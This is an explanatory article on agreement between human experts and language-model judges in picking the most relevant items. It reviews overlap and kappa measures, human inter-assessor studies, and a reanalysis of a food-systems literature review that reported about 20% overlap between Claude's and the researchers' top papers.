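# How far human experts and AI models agree on which items are most relevant

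## What a relevance judgement is and how overlap is measured

A relevance judgement is a decision about how well an item, such as a paper, web page or news article, serves a stated question or purpose. It can be a yes or no, or a grade on a scale. Until recently, scholars, librarians and people paid to assess documents for search-engine tests made nearly all of these judgements. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make many of them, mostly because experts don't have time to read everything. An assessor can therefore be a person or a model, and researchers call a model that does this job an LLM judge.

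Suppose an expert and a model each pick the best 40 papers from the same few hundred. Their overlap is the share of papers that appear on both lists. A literature review on food systems, discussed in its own section below, found an overlap of 20% among the top-rated papers. We can't tell from that percentage alone whether the model judged poorly, the two assessors wanted different things, or they wanted the same thing but judged it inconsistently.

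### Relevant to whom, and for what

An item is always relevant to something, even if that something is unstated. Saracevic (2007), a review of three decades of research in information science, defines relevance as a relation between an item and a person's question, task or state of knowledge, with respect to some property and to some degree. Almost all scholarly definitions fit one template, in which relevance is a measure of some kind of fit between a document and a request, as determined by some judge, so the judge is part of the definition. The question "Which of these papers are most relevant?" is incomplete, and two assessors who receive it will each have to decide what the papers should be relevant to and how to judge the fit.

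Assessors can judge relevance in several senses. An item has topical relevance if it is about the subject. Saracevic separates this from cognitive relevance, which depends on what the reader already knows and includes novelty and informativeness, and from situational relevance, which is usefulness for the decision or task at hand. Importance is a separate criterion, the weight a paper carries in its field regardless of who is reading. For a doctor writing a guideline on malaria bed nets, the most famous early trial is on topic and important but already familiar. A minor paper on how often people in one district wash their nets might change the recommendation. An assessor who ranks by importance puts the trial first, while one who ranks by usefulness puts the washing paper first, and both rankings are correct by their own criterion.

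A page can be on topic without being useful. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for whether lemons cure cancer. A page that recommends lemons as a cure is on topic, but it is useless or worse to anyone who wants a correct answer.

Scholars disagree over whether an item must be on topic to be relevant. In Soergel's scheme, as Saracevic describes it, an item must be on topic before it can be pertinent (the reader can understand and use it), and pertinent before it has utility (it tells the reader something new). Others hold that off-topic papers can matter just as much. Their best evidence comes from medicine, where Swanson and Smalheiser read separate literatures side by side and found new connections, some of which clinical tests later confirmed. Saracevic adds that expertise makes such connections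 easier to see, while a reader with little expertise matches words much as a machine would. If so, the papers on which an expert and a model disagree may include some of the expert's best finds. But Saracevic was writing about search systems that matched words. Today's language models do much more, so the old division between human and machine relevance needs new evidence.

People use many criteria at once. In the companion article, Saracevic (2007) collects studies in which researchers watched or interviewed people as they chose documents. Barry interviewed 18 academic users and sorted their reasons into 23 categories. Schamber did the same with 30 users of weather information and found 22 categories. When the two compared their results, they found ten criteria that both groups used.

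Judgements also shift during a project. Smithson followed 22 graduate students through a semester-long report. Of the documents that a student had called relevant at the start, 82% were still relevant at the end, but the students cited only 12% of them. The same person's lists of relevant papers and cited papers would therefore overlap poorly, which matters when a study uses a reference list as the record of what an expert found relevant.

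### Asking a model to judge

The simplest method, called pointwise prompting, shows the model one item at a time. In an early trial in February 2023, Faggioli and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was an expert assessor, gave it a topic and part of a document, and asked it to answer yes if any part was relevant. The prompt used the relevance standard of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of search-engine tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has organised since 1992. By that standard, a relevant document is on topic and "of potential value to the user". This low bar suits somebody who wants everything on a subject, but it is little help in choosing 40 papers out of 300.

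To judge degrees of relevance, an assessor needs a scale. Faggioli and colleagues also used TREC's four grades (irrelevant, related, highly relevant, perfectly relevant) and put five graded examples into the prompt. A short scale can leave too many papers tied. If the model gives 90 of 280 papers the top grade, choosing 40 of them for the list requires a criterion other than the relevance grade.

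Alternatively, the model compares two items and names the more relevant one. Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SABER-Math* because single scores can be noisy. For each of 1,000 mathematics problems, they ranked 150 candidate problems by relevance. Comparing every pair would have taken 11,175 comparisons per ranking, so they ran a 20-round Swiss tournament, as used in chess, which pairs candidates of similar standing. They then turned the wins and losses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each item a strength. In this model, the chance that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths.

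A model can also rank the whole list at once. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, put a query and eight news articles into a single prompt and asked for a ranking of all eight, with relevance to the query as the only stated goal. They shuffled the articles first because models tend to favour certain positions in a prompt regardless of content. Setwise prompting falls between comparing pairs and ranking whole lists. The model picks the most relevant item from a small set, and a sorting algorithm builds the ranking from many such picks. *SPD* (2026) rates setwise prompting as the best compromise between quality and efficiency among methods that need no extra training, and finds that scoring items one at a time is efficient but less effective.

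How well a model ranks items can depend heavily on the procedure used. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several procedures by having nine open-weight models rank the same 100 passages per query, then scoring the top ten of each ranking on a standard quality measure from 0 to 1. The small model Qwen3.5 4B scored 0.698 when it repeatedly picked the best of three passages, and 0.518 when it saw all the remaining passages and repeatedly removed the worst. The much larger Qwen3.5 27B scored 0.733 and 0.676 with the same two procedures. A low overlap with an expert therefore reflects both the model and the procedure, and "the model's top 40" is shorthand for the top 40 it gives under a particular procedure.

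### Counting what two lists share

The clean case is a fixed candidate pool, where all assessors choose from the same items. (The pool is open when each assessor searches alone.) Let the pool hold N items, let one assessor pick k of them and the other l, and let m items appear on both lists. Then:

- shared fraction = m / k, where k is the length of whichever list the study names as the base;
- Jaccard overlap = m / (k + l − m), the items on both lists divided by the distinct items on either;
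- Cohen's kappa = (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the share of all N items on which the two assessors agree, counting joint rejections as well as joint picks, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. For picks from a pool, c = (k/N)(l/N) + (1 − k/N)(1 − l/N).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Many studies treat one assessor's decisions, usually a person's, as correct, and these are called the reference judgements. Recall is then the fraction of the reference list that the other assessor also chose, and precision is the fraction of the other assessor's list that is also on the reference list.

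If two assessors each pick 40 of 280 items at random, each item on the first list has a one-in-seven chance of being on the second, so the lists will share an average of 40 × 40 / 280, or 5.7, items. That is 14% of each list and a Jaccard overlap of about 8%. About 97% of such random pairs of lists share between two and ten items, and nearly one in five share eight or more, which is at least 20% of each list. A single overlap of 20% would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance with these list lengths and this pool.

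If the pool instead holds 1,000 items, with 50 picks each and 10 in common, the shared fraction is again 20%, but chance would produce only 2.5 common items, a quarter of the actual number. The two assessors also agree on 920 of the 1,000 items, the 10 that both picked and the 910 that both rejected, so a paper could truthfully report 92% agreement. But two assessors who each reject 95% of items would agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16.

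| Two lists from a fixed pool | Shared fraction | Jaccard overlap | Items agreed on | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 of 280, at random (5.7 shared on average) | 14% | 8% | 76% | 0 |
| 50 and 50 of 1,000, 10 shared | 20% | 11% | 92% | 0.16 |
| 40 and 120 of 280, all 40 shared | 100% of the short list, 33% of the long one | 33% | 71% | 0.36 |

When both lists have the same length, a formula can convert one measure into another. If s is the shared fraction, the Jaccard overlap is s / (2 − s), which is lower than s unless the lists are identical or have nothing in common. Kappa is (s − q) / (1 − q), where q is the fraction of the pool that each assessor picks. Kappa therefore corrects the shared fraction for chance, and calculating it from a published overlap requires knowing the size of the pool.

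The meaning of an overlap score depends on pool size, because top-three lists overlap more by chance when the pool is small. In the eight-article pools of Arat and Sefer, three language models had top-three Jaccard overlaps of 0.25 to 0.27 with a random ordering, which is what chance predicts for three out of eight. In a second experiment, each query had 100 passages, and the top-three lists of GPT-5.4-mini and of a smaller model trained specifically for ranking had a Jaccard overlap of 0.231. That figure is slightly lower, but chance would give only about 0.02 with 100 passages. The two rankers still chose mostly different passages, even though 74% and 69% of their top-three passages were relevant by TREC's grades. Every query had at least five highly relevant passages, more than a top-three list can hold.

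Unlike the measures so far, rank-biased overlap takes account of the order within each list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that are incomplete or share only some members, so it also works for open pools. It is a weighted average of the fraction of items the two lists share in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with weights that shrink at a fixed rate. At a setting of 0.9, each depth counts 90% as much as the depth above it; a lower setting puts more of the weight at the top. Identical rankings score 1 and rankings with nothing in common score 0.

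Overlap measures are weakest when rankings contain ties. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that in TREC web-search rankings from 2009 to 2014, about 26% of documents had the same score as some other document, in groups of a dozen or so. Software that breaks ties by document number puts tied documents in the same order in both rankings, which inflates the measured similarity. An LLM judge that sorts 280 papers into four grades must produce much larger groups of ties.

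A study can also rank search systems by quality, once from the model's judgements and once from people's, and compare these system rankings instead of the labels on individual items. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) distinguishes this indirect check from a direct one, which compares the labels themselves.

### What noise alone does to the top of a list

Small errors do the most damage at the top of a ranking, and tables in Taylor and Russell (1939) show how much. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* examines how far a hiring test helps an employer who takes only the best scorers. It assumes that test scores and job performance follow bell curves with a known correlation. For each correlation, the tables give the share of the top scorers who will also be among the best workers. If both cut-offs are at the same point, such as the top tenth, that share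 is the fraction of members that the two top lists have in common.

| Correlation between the two sets of scores | Top 5% of each | Top 10% of each | Top 20% of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| 0.70 | 39% | 47% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 64% | 69% | 75% |

Two raters whose scores correlate at 0.5 share about a third of the items in their top tenth. At 0.9, which would count as excellent agreement in almost any field, they still differ on three in ten of those items. The overlap also falls as the list gets more selective, from 67% for the top half to 24% for the top twentieth at a correlation of 0.5.

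Low overlap doesn't require any difference of opinion. Imagine two assessors with exactly the same criteria, each of whom gives a score equal to the item's true merit plus a personal error that varies as much as merit does. Their scores correlate at 0.5, and their top tenths share about a third of their items. Yet each assessor's scores correlate with true merit at about 0.7, so each list contains nearly half of the true best tenth. Someone who saw only the 32% overlap would probably conclude, wrongly, that the two disagree about what makes a paper good. Real grades seldom follow a bell curve, especially on a four-point scale, so the tables are useful for comparison but don't predict the overlap in real studies. Before interpreting an overlap of a third as a difference in criteria, readers should know how well an assessor agrees with their own earlier grades, or with a colleague who has the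 same instructions.

### Six possible causes of a small overlap

At least six things can make two lists differ, and most real comparisons probably contain several of them at once.

1. Different criteria. One assessor ranks by topic and another by usefulness, novelty or importance. Written instructions reduce this without abolishing it: Arat and Sefer told all their models to rank by relevance only, and GPT-5-mini still tended to pick articles that repeated one another, while Llama 3.1 8B picked more varied ones when it had five places to fill.

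2. Noise. An assessor who grades the same pile twice will not produce the same list twice. Averaging several rounds of grading shrinks this cause and leaves a difference in criteria untouched, so repeated judgements give researchers a way to tell the two apart.

3. Different thresholds. Two assessors can put the items in the same order and stop at different points. In the last row of the first table above, one assessor accepts 40 items and the other accepts the same 40 plus 80 more; kappa is only 0.36, although they might not disagree about the order of a single pair. This tendency to accept more items or give higher grades is leniency. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) measures it with two figures: the overrate ratio, which is the proportion of items that the model grades higher than the human did, and the mean bias, which is the average of the model's grade minus the human grade.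 Lists of fixed length remove much of the problem, since both assessors then have to stop at the same place.

4. Different candidate pools. Nobody can pick a paper that they never saw. If only half of the papers on the expert's list came up in the model's search, the shared fraction of that list cannot pass 50%, however well the model judges. An open pool tests searching and judging together, and the overlap figure cannot separate them.

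5. Error in the reference judgements. People get tired, skim and misread. Every item that the expert accepted or missed by mistake counts against a model that got it right. Faggioli and colleagues point out where this leads: as long as human labels are the gold standard, a model that judged better than the humans would simply look wrong wherever it differed from them. To find out, someone has to go back to the disputed items and judge them again, preferably without knowing who chose what.

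6. The counting rule. The same lists can yield 20% or 11%, depending on whether the researcher reports the shared fraction or the Jaccard overlap. On graded scales the cut between "relevant" and "not relevant" matters as well. Faggioli and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with TREC's assessors on 10,828 pairs of questions and passages, and found a kappa of 0.26 with only the two highest grades counted as relevant. If the "related" grade counts too, the same table of judgements gives 0.42. The choice of opponent has a similar effect. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) warns that agreement with a majority vote overstates agreement with a person, and therefore sets OpenAI's model o3 against single annotators. In the example of the two noisy assessors, replacing one of them with the average of three equally noisy colleagues raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.61 and the shared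 top tenth from 32% to about 40%, and the remaining assessor has not changed a single grade.

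## How far human experts agree with one another

Researchers have measured agreement between human experts since the 1950s, and the share of picks that two experts have in common is usually closer to 25% than to 80%. An overlap of 20% between an expert and a model is therefore less alarming than it would be if experts normally shared 80% of their picks.

The first attempt to evaluate search methods failed because the judges disagreed about which documents were relevant. Two organisations with rival indexing systems searched the same 15,000 documents for answers to 98 requests, then separately judged the relevance of the results. Even after each side had considered the other's picks, their agreement was only 30.9%. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) recounts that later organisers learned from this never to use more than one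 judge per question.

People don't fully agree with themselves either. Saracevic describes a 1964 experiment in which 46 technical professionals judged which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their interests, then did so again a month later. Agreement between their first and second judgements was 54% when they had the full documents and 70% when they had only the citations. Agreement between people seems to increase with expertise. When Rees and Schultz asked several groups to judge 16 documents for a diabetes project, agreement was 58% among medical researchers and 40% among librarians who didn't do searches. Saracevic puts the typical overlap in judgements between different populations at around 30%, but treats that as a hypothesis because each study used its own measures.

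Agreement drops much further when people also do their own searching. Two groups of physicians and one of librarians searched a medical database on the same 78 clinical questions. Together they found 1,525 relevant articles, but only 53 (3.5%) turned up in all three groups' searches. When people search for articles instead of judging a fixed set, most of the disagreement may come from differences in what they retrieve.

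### Three assessors per topic

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) examined whether such disagreement makes search-engine tests unreliable. At TREC, which is run by the US standards institute NIST, the person who writes a topic (a search request with an explanation) normally judges all the documents for it. For each of 48 topics from the fourth TREC, two more assessors independently re-judged a sample of up to 200 documents that the first assessor had called relevant and up to 200 that the first assessor had rejected. NIST used 14 assessors in all.

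The Jaccard overlap between any two assessors' sets of relevant documents was between 42% and 49%. If both sets were the same size, each assessor would have judged about 60% to 65% of the other's documents relevant. The overlap among all three assessors was lower, at 30%, because all three had to judge a document relevant for it to count as shared. A similar exercise on the sixth TREC, with judges from the University of Waterloo and more than 13,000 documents, found an overlap of 33%.

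These levels of agreement limit how well a machine can be expected to perform. NIST's conference slide *What is going on here?* attributes to Voorhees an upper limit of 65% precision at 65% recall. A search engine that exceeded this would agree with the first assessor more closely than a second trained assessor does.

Some topics also show far more disagreement than the averages suggest. *26-Sep Voorhees* (2013), a page of student notes on the study, quotes the example of Topic 219, for which the first assessor found 133 relevant documents. Of the two other assessors, one rejected 78 of these, and the other rejected all 133 and accepted a different document.

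Voorhees then ranked the 33 search systems in the test by average precision, a score that is higher when a system puts relevant documents nearer the top. She repeated the ranking with many combinations of assessors, and the order hardly changed. The average correlation between rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.938 according to NIST. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so on average about 16 of the 528 pairs of systems were in opposite order in two rankings.

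### Why the averages hold still

People can disagree about half the relevant documents and still agree on which search engine is best, mainly because each search engine's score is an average over many topics. Another reason is that most disputes concern borderline documents, which search engines tend to rank below the ones that everybody accepts.

A strict assessor lowers every system's score on a topic, but a shift that affects all systems equally doesn't change their ranking. The remaining differences between assessors are closer to chance. A new assessor may prefer the documents that system A found and system B missed, but may favor system B on the next topic.

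Suppose system A scores 0.03 higher than system B on average, and changing the assessor shifts the gap on any one topic by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10. With only one topic, B would score higher about 38% of the time. Over 48 independent topics, the standard deviation of the average gap falls by a factor of about seven (the square root of 48) to 0.014, so B would score higher only about 2% of the time.

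Two smaller studies in Saracevic's review fit this explanation. Burgin compared six ways of representing documents on 100 medical queries, using four sets of judgements. The average results barely changed with the set of judgements, although results for individual queries often did. Wallis and Thom compared two search techniques on only seven queries, and which technique ranked higher depended on the judgements used.

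Someone who asks a model for the best 40 papers on a subject has only one topic, so results can't be averaged across topics. A stable ranking of systems is not evidence that a second expert would choose the same 40 papers. Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that absolute scores change whenever the assessor changes.

### The same test on modern queries

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment on 43 web queries from 2019 that came without any explanation of what the searcher wanted. Eight academics who work on search re-judged the passages, two to a query. Cohen's kappa between them and the original assessors was 0.28 to 0.31 for yes-or-no relevance, and only 0.11 to 0.19 on TREC's four grades. The kappa of 0.26 that Faggioli and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and TREC's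 assessors looks much better next to those numbers, though the two studies used different data, so they can't be strictly compared.

Assessors sometimes disagreed because they read the query differently. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other rejected nearly everything, imagining a reader who already knew the medical terms and needed only the link between the two conditions. Despite such disagreements, the system rankings correlated with a tau of 0.897.

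Parry and colleagues also treated the new assessors as a search engine, ranking passages by the assessors' average grade and scoring the top ten against the original judgements, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The humans scored 0.81, and the best rankers built on language models, RankZephyr and RankGPT, had reached 0.78 to 0.80. By this measure, models that are now well out of date came about as close to the original assessors as other experts did. Parry and colleagues suggest that any system scoring above 0.81 may have learned the quirks of the original assessors.

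### Relevant, but only just

A yes-or-no judgement can hide a large difference in standards. For *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, Sormunen (2002) had nine master's students re-judge 5,271 documents from 38 TREC topics on a four-point scale that separated documents rich in information on the topic from those that barely touched it. By Saracevic's account, the students rated 25% of the documents that TREC had called relevant as not relevant and another 36% as marginal, which leaves about 39% for the two upper grades. They accepted only 1% of the documents that TREC had rejected.

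This lopsided pattern suggests that the experts differed more in how relevant an item had to be to count than in how they ranked the items. According to *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation* (2002), TREC counted a document as relevant if even one sentence pertained to the request.

People don't agree much when asked directly for the best items. In a later study by Voorhees, which Saracevic also reviews, three assessors named the best page or pages for each of 50 web topics and agreed on 34%. System rankings also became less stable when only highly relevant documents counted.

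### Two committees, one pile of papers

The closest human parallel to an expert and a model each picking their top 40 is a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees judged quality and interest, not relevance to a question, but they also chose a short list from a fixed pool. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process. One committee accepted 43 and the other 44, with 22 in common, so each rejected about half of what the other accepted.

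The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found almost the same result in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The two committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, including 99 that both accepted. They disagreed on 23.0% of all submissions, and on average each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted.

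Beygelzimer and colleagues then worked out what would have happened with a higher or lower bar. The table restates their figures as shared fractions, averaged over the two committees.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Shared fraction | Expected at random | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or "spotlights" | 3.1% | 11% | 3% | 0.08 |
| Actual acceptances minus the borderline ones | 16.0% | 37% | 16% | 0.25 |
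| Actual acceptances | 22.7% | 49% | 23% | 0.35 |
| Actual acceptances plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 57% | 34% | 0.35 |

The top row compares the papers that two committees of specialists chose as the very best after reading the same papers for the same conference. One committee listed 29 papers and the other 25. Three papers were on both lists, an overlap of about one in nine.

Highly selective decisions are hard to reproduce because few papers score far above the threshold for acceptance. Most accepted papers clear it narrowly, with some help from a generous reviewer, and a new set of reviewers may be less generous. Many other papers fall just below the threshold, and a few of them will be accepted the second time by chance. Cortes and Lawrence estimated the size of this effect by splitting each reviewer's score into a part shared with the paper's other reviewers, a fixed offset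 for harsh or lenient reviewers, and a remainder reflecting the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores after the offset was removed.

In 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation alone would lead the committees to share about half of their accepted papers at the actual acceptance rate, which matches the result. For the top 3%, they would share about a quarter, but they shared only 11%. That was three papers, so the shortfall could be chance. Another plausible cause is that the people who chose the talks and spotlights also considered criteria such as interest to a broad audience, which gave them more to disagree about.

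Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs, who oversee the reviews, what the other committee had written about disputed papers. In 48% of responses, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had missed a faulty proof or closely related earlier work that the other had found. Some authors also replied in detail only to the committee whose reviews were more favorable, which may have increased the disagreement.

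Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that two committees chose well, because both could simply have picked the papers with the most references. Among the papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between review scores and citations seven years later. Any correlation is harder to see among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. Scores did predict citations among the rejected papers, so reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

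### GPT-4 as a second reviewer

In a 2023 study, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write feedback on papers from 15 Nature-family journals and from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They extracted the comments from each review and matched those that made the same point. On the Nature-family papers, two human reviewers' comments overlapped by 28.6%, and GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's by about as much. The researchers also shuffled reviews between papers to check whether GPT-4 was making remarks that would fit any manuscript, and concluded that it could give specific feedback. The work also appears in a doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026).

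Review comments aren't relevance judgements, and reviewers can choose from anything one could say about a paper. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result is little evidence of what current models can do. But the study was right to compare human reviewers with each other too, because otherwise an overlap of under a third would have looked like a failure by the model.

Overlap between two people ranged from 3.5% to well over half in the experiments above, depending on the pool, the instructions, the length of the list and the measure. Any comparison between experts and a model therefore needs a human-human figure from the same study, computed in the same way.

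## A food-systems literature review with 20% overlap in top-rated papers

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, had two researchers and two language models grade the same 280 papers on how food systems change. The researchers settled on the 31 papers they thought most relevant, and Anthropic's model Claude also put 31 papers in its top grade. Only six papers were on both lists, an overlap of about 20%. Lahlou and colleagues attribute the disagreement to "mainstreaming", in which language models favour the dominant view in a field while experts look for what a paper contributes. The disagreement is real, but the study's appendices suggest that the overlap was higher than 20%, and the researchers did not measure how mainstream either list was.

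### How the four raters worked

Members of the Food Socioscope, a project that has collected 600 case studies of sustainable food initiatives in 35 countries, wanted a review of two literatures, one on how whole systems shift towards sustainability and the other on how unwritten rules and power politics shape food governance. Much of this work uses the Multi-Level Perspective, a theory in which innovations grow in sheltered niches and then change the established system, within limits set by wider conditions.

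The team found its first papers by hand and used them as examples for searches with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude. At about 175 papers, they asked ChatGPT for 20 more on each subject, and they stopped at 280. All four raters graded papers from this pool, so different candidate pools can't explain why their grades differ. The senior author, Saadi Lahlou, also tested the AI-assisted search. Lahlou thought a less common theory called "arenas of development" fitted the project's data better than the Multi-Level Perspective, and didn't mention it to see whether the search would find it, but the search did not.

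A grade of one star meant a paper was broadly related to the project. Two stars meant it was highly relevant and had either solid methods or a key theory, and three meant it was highly relevant, solid and original.

The human raters were Annabelle Gouttebroze and Julian Madera, two early-career researchers who co-wrote the study. They discussed their criteria, which were a paper's data, methods, theory and originality, and then graded separately. For each of the 280 papers, they started with the abstract and an AI-written summary, and stopped there if these looked unpromising. Otherwise they read the introduction, methods and conclusion. They read in full only the key papers and those where the AI summary had several errors.

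OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, graded the papers from summaries of about 300 words with notes on methods, strengths and weaknesses. The researchers had corrected this material. They also gave the model the star definitions and a description of the project, which stressed interviews with practitioners and what happens "on the ground" in food. They did not show it their own grades.

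Lahlou and colleagues gave Claude "the full literature table", which had columns for the human grades and for ChatGPT's grades and reasons, and they don't say whether they emptied those columns first. If they didn't, Claude's agreement with the other raters may be too high. Claude also gave one star to a handful of books and articles, commenting that it couldn't access them. The version was probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which wrote the reviews discussed below. Newer models have replaced both it and GPT-4o.

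### Agreement across all the grades

Lahlou and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters, on the 253 to 270 papers that both had graded.

| Pair of raters | Cohen's kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gouttebroze and Madera | 0.310 | 0.23 to 0.39 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.222 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Madera and Claude | 0.172 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| Gouttebroze and Claude | 0.129 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
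| Madera and ChatGPT | 0.011 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
| Gouttebroze and ChatGPT | −0.008 | −0.09 to 0.07 |

The humans agreed with each other only moderately, but more than either agreed with a model. Claude's agreement with them was weak, and ChatGPT's was no better than chance. A kappa of 0.13 or 0.17 isn't unusual even between people. Agreement was about as low for the academics who regraded web passages for Parry and colleagues, although their task was different.

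The second row of the table is the best evidence that the models used different criteria from the humans. A rater whose grades were just noisy should agree a little with everybody, but ChatGPT agreed with Claude and with neither human. The two models therefore seem to have rewarded something that Gouttebroze and Madera did not. However, it is uncertain what Claude saw, and it might have copied some of ChatGPT's grades, which would weaken this evidence.

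Leniency explains almost nothing. The average grade was 1.79 for Gouttebroze, 1.87 for Madera, 1.90 for ChatGPT and 1.80 for Claude.

The models spread their grades less, with standard deviations of 0.55 (ChatGPT) and 0.63 (Claude), against 0.76 for Gouttebroze and 0.69 for Madera. Lahlou and colleagues call this a 19% loss of "discriminatory capacity" and link it to a habit of avoiding strong verdicts. But a wide spread doesn't prove good discrimination. Grades of one, two or three stars assigned at random with equal probability would have a standard deviation of 0.82, higher than any of these, without separating relevant papers from irrelevant ones.

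Claude's ratings were narrowly spread, with more than half of the papers getting two stars, so a small change in its judgement of a few dozen similar papers could have produced a different top 31. Neither model graded the papers a second time, even though Lahlou and colleagues note that the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Without a repeat, we can't tell how much of the gap between Claude's top papers and the humans' comes from disagreement with the humans and how much from variation between Claude's runs.

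### Six shared papers, or nine

The two lists have 31 papers each and share six, which is 19.4% of either list, rounded to 20%. The Jaccard overlap is 11%. Two lists of 31 picked at random from a pool of 280 would share 3.4 papers on average, or 11% of each list, and about one random pair in nine would share six or more. Taken at face value, the result is weak evidence that Claude could recognise the humans' favourites at all.

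The count of six shared papers is probably wrong. One appendix lists Claude's grade for each of the 31 human picks. Claude gave nine of them three stars, but only six of the nine are ticked as overlaps. The other three, on food markets in Montreal, gradual change in local food planning, and campaigns against food waste, have the same grades as the six. A separate appendix prints both reference lists in full, and they have eight papers in common.

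| Way of counting | Papers shared | Shared fraction | Cohen's kappa | Random pairs that share at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as shared by the authors | 6 | 19% | 0.09 | 11% |
| On both printed reference lists | 8 | 26% | 0.17 | 1% |
| Human picks with three stars from Claude | 9 | 29% | 0.20 | 0.3% |

Three more papers in the overlap are enough to turn a result that could easily be luck into weak but real agreement. The exact overlap is hard to settle because the appendices also conflict on individual papers. Claude gave a survey about food as a commons two stars according to the main ratings table, but three according to the list of human picks. The human reference list includes a 2020 article on farming in Nicaragua that both humans had given two stars. The Nicaraguan paper that all four raters gave three stars is a 2023 article by some of the same people, which is on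 Claude's list, so somebody seems to have mixed up the two.

Of the 22 human picks that missed Claude's top grade, 17 got two stars, one step below the top, and five got one. In total, Claude gave at least two stars to 26 of the 31 human picks (84%), compared with about two-thirds of all the papers, which is only a modest difference.

### The humans' own top lists

Lahlou and colleagues don't report how many top-graded papers the two humans had in common, but the number can be counted from their ratings table. The figures below cover the first 162 papers in the table that Gouttebroze, Madera and Claude all graded, most of them from the literature on transitions.

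| Papers with three stars from | Share that also had three stars from Gouttebroze | Share that also had three stars from Madera |
|---|---|---|
| Gouttebroze (31 papers) | – | 65% |
| Madera (30 papers) | 67% | – |
| Claude (20 papers) | 35% | 35% |
| Any paper, picked at random | 19% | 19% |

The two humans shared 20 of their top papers, or about two-thirds. Claude shared seven with each of them. By this measure, Claude's agreement with each human was about a third of the way from chance to the level of agreement between the two humans. Claude did worse on the 20 papers that both humans rated top. Only three of its own 20 top papers were among them, and chance alone would produce two or three. ChatGPT gave three stars to 11 of the 162 papers. Gouttebroze also gave three stars to one of those, Madera to two and Claude to four.

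The humans agreed with each other far more than with Claude, at least on the top-rated papers. But their figure overstates their independent agreement, because after grading separately, Gouttebroze and Madera discussed 20 papers on which they had differed and changed their grades to match. They also work on the same project and had talked about what a good paper looks like, while Claude and ChatGPT had no such conversation.

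The table doesn't mark the changed grades, but Madera may have given some papers their third star only in the discussion. He recorded seven of the 20 joint favourites as "not read", meaning that he had seen at most the abstract and the AI summary, and the team normally used that label for papers it considered unrelated to the project. If all seven got their third star from him in the discussion, the two humans would have shared 13 papers at first, which is 57% of Madera's shorter list and 42% of Gouttebroze's. The matching figures for Claude and Gouttebroze are 35% and 23%, so the humans would still have agreed more, though by a smaller margin.

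Two colleagues on one project are a small sample of expert opinion. A food economist or a plant scientist might have shared no more top-rated papers with Gouttebroze than Claude did. The study can't rule this out because it has only one topic, one pair of experts and one set of grades from each model.

### Is the model's taste mainstream?

Lahlou and colleagues use mainstreaming to explain the low overlap and also treat the overlap as an indirect sign of mainstreaming. This is circular unless other evidence shows that Claude's papers were more conventional. They didn't compare the two lists by citations, journal or author affiliation.

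They propose that a model's output drifts towards established theories because these dominate its training text, and that companies pull the output further towards the middle by training their models to please users and avoid controversy. This is a reasonable guess about how a model writes without specific instructions, but applying it to how a model grades papers against a written brief is conjecture.

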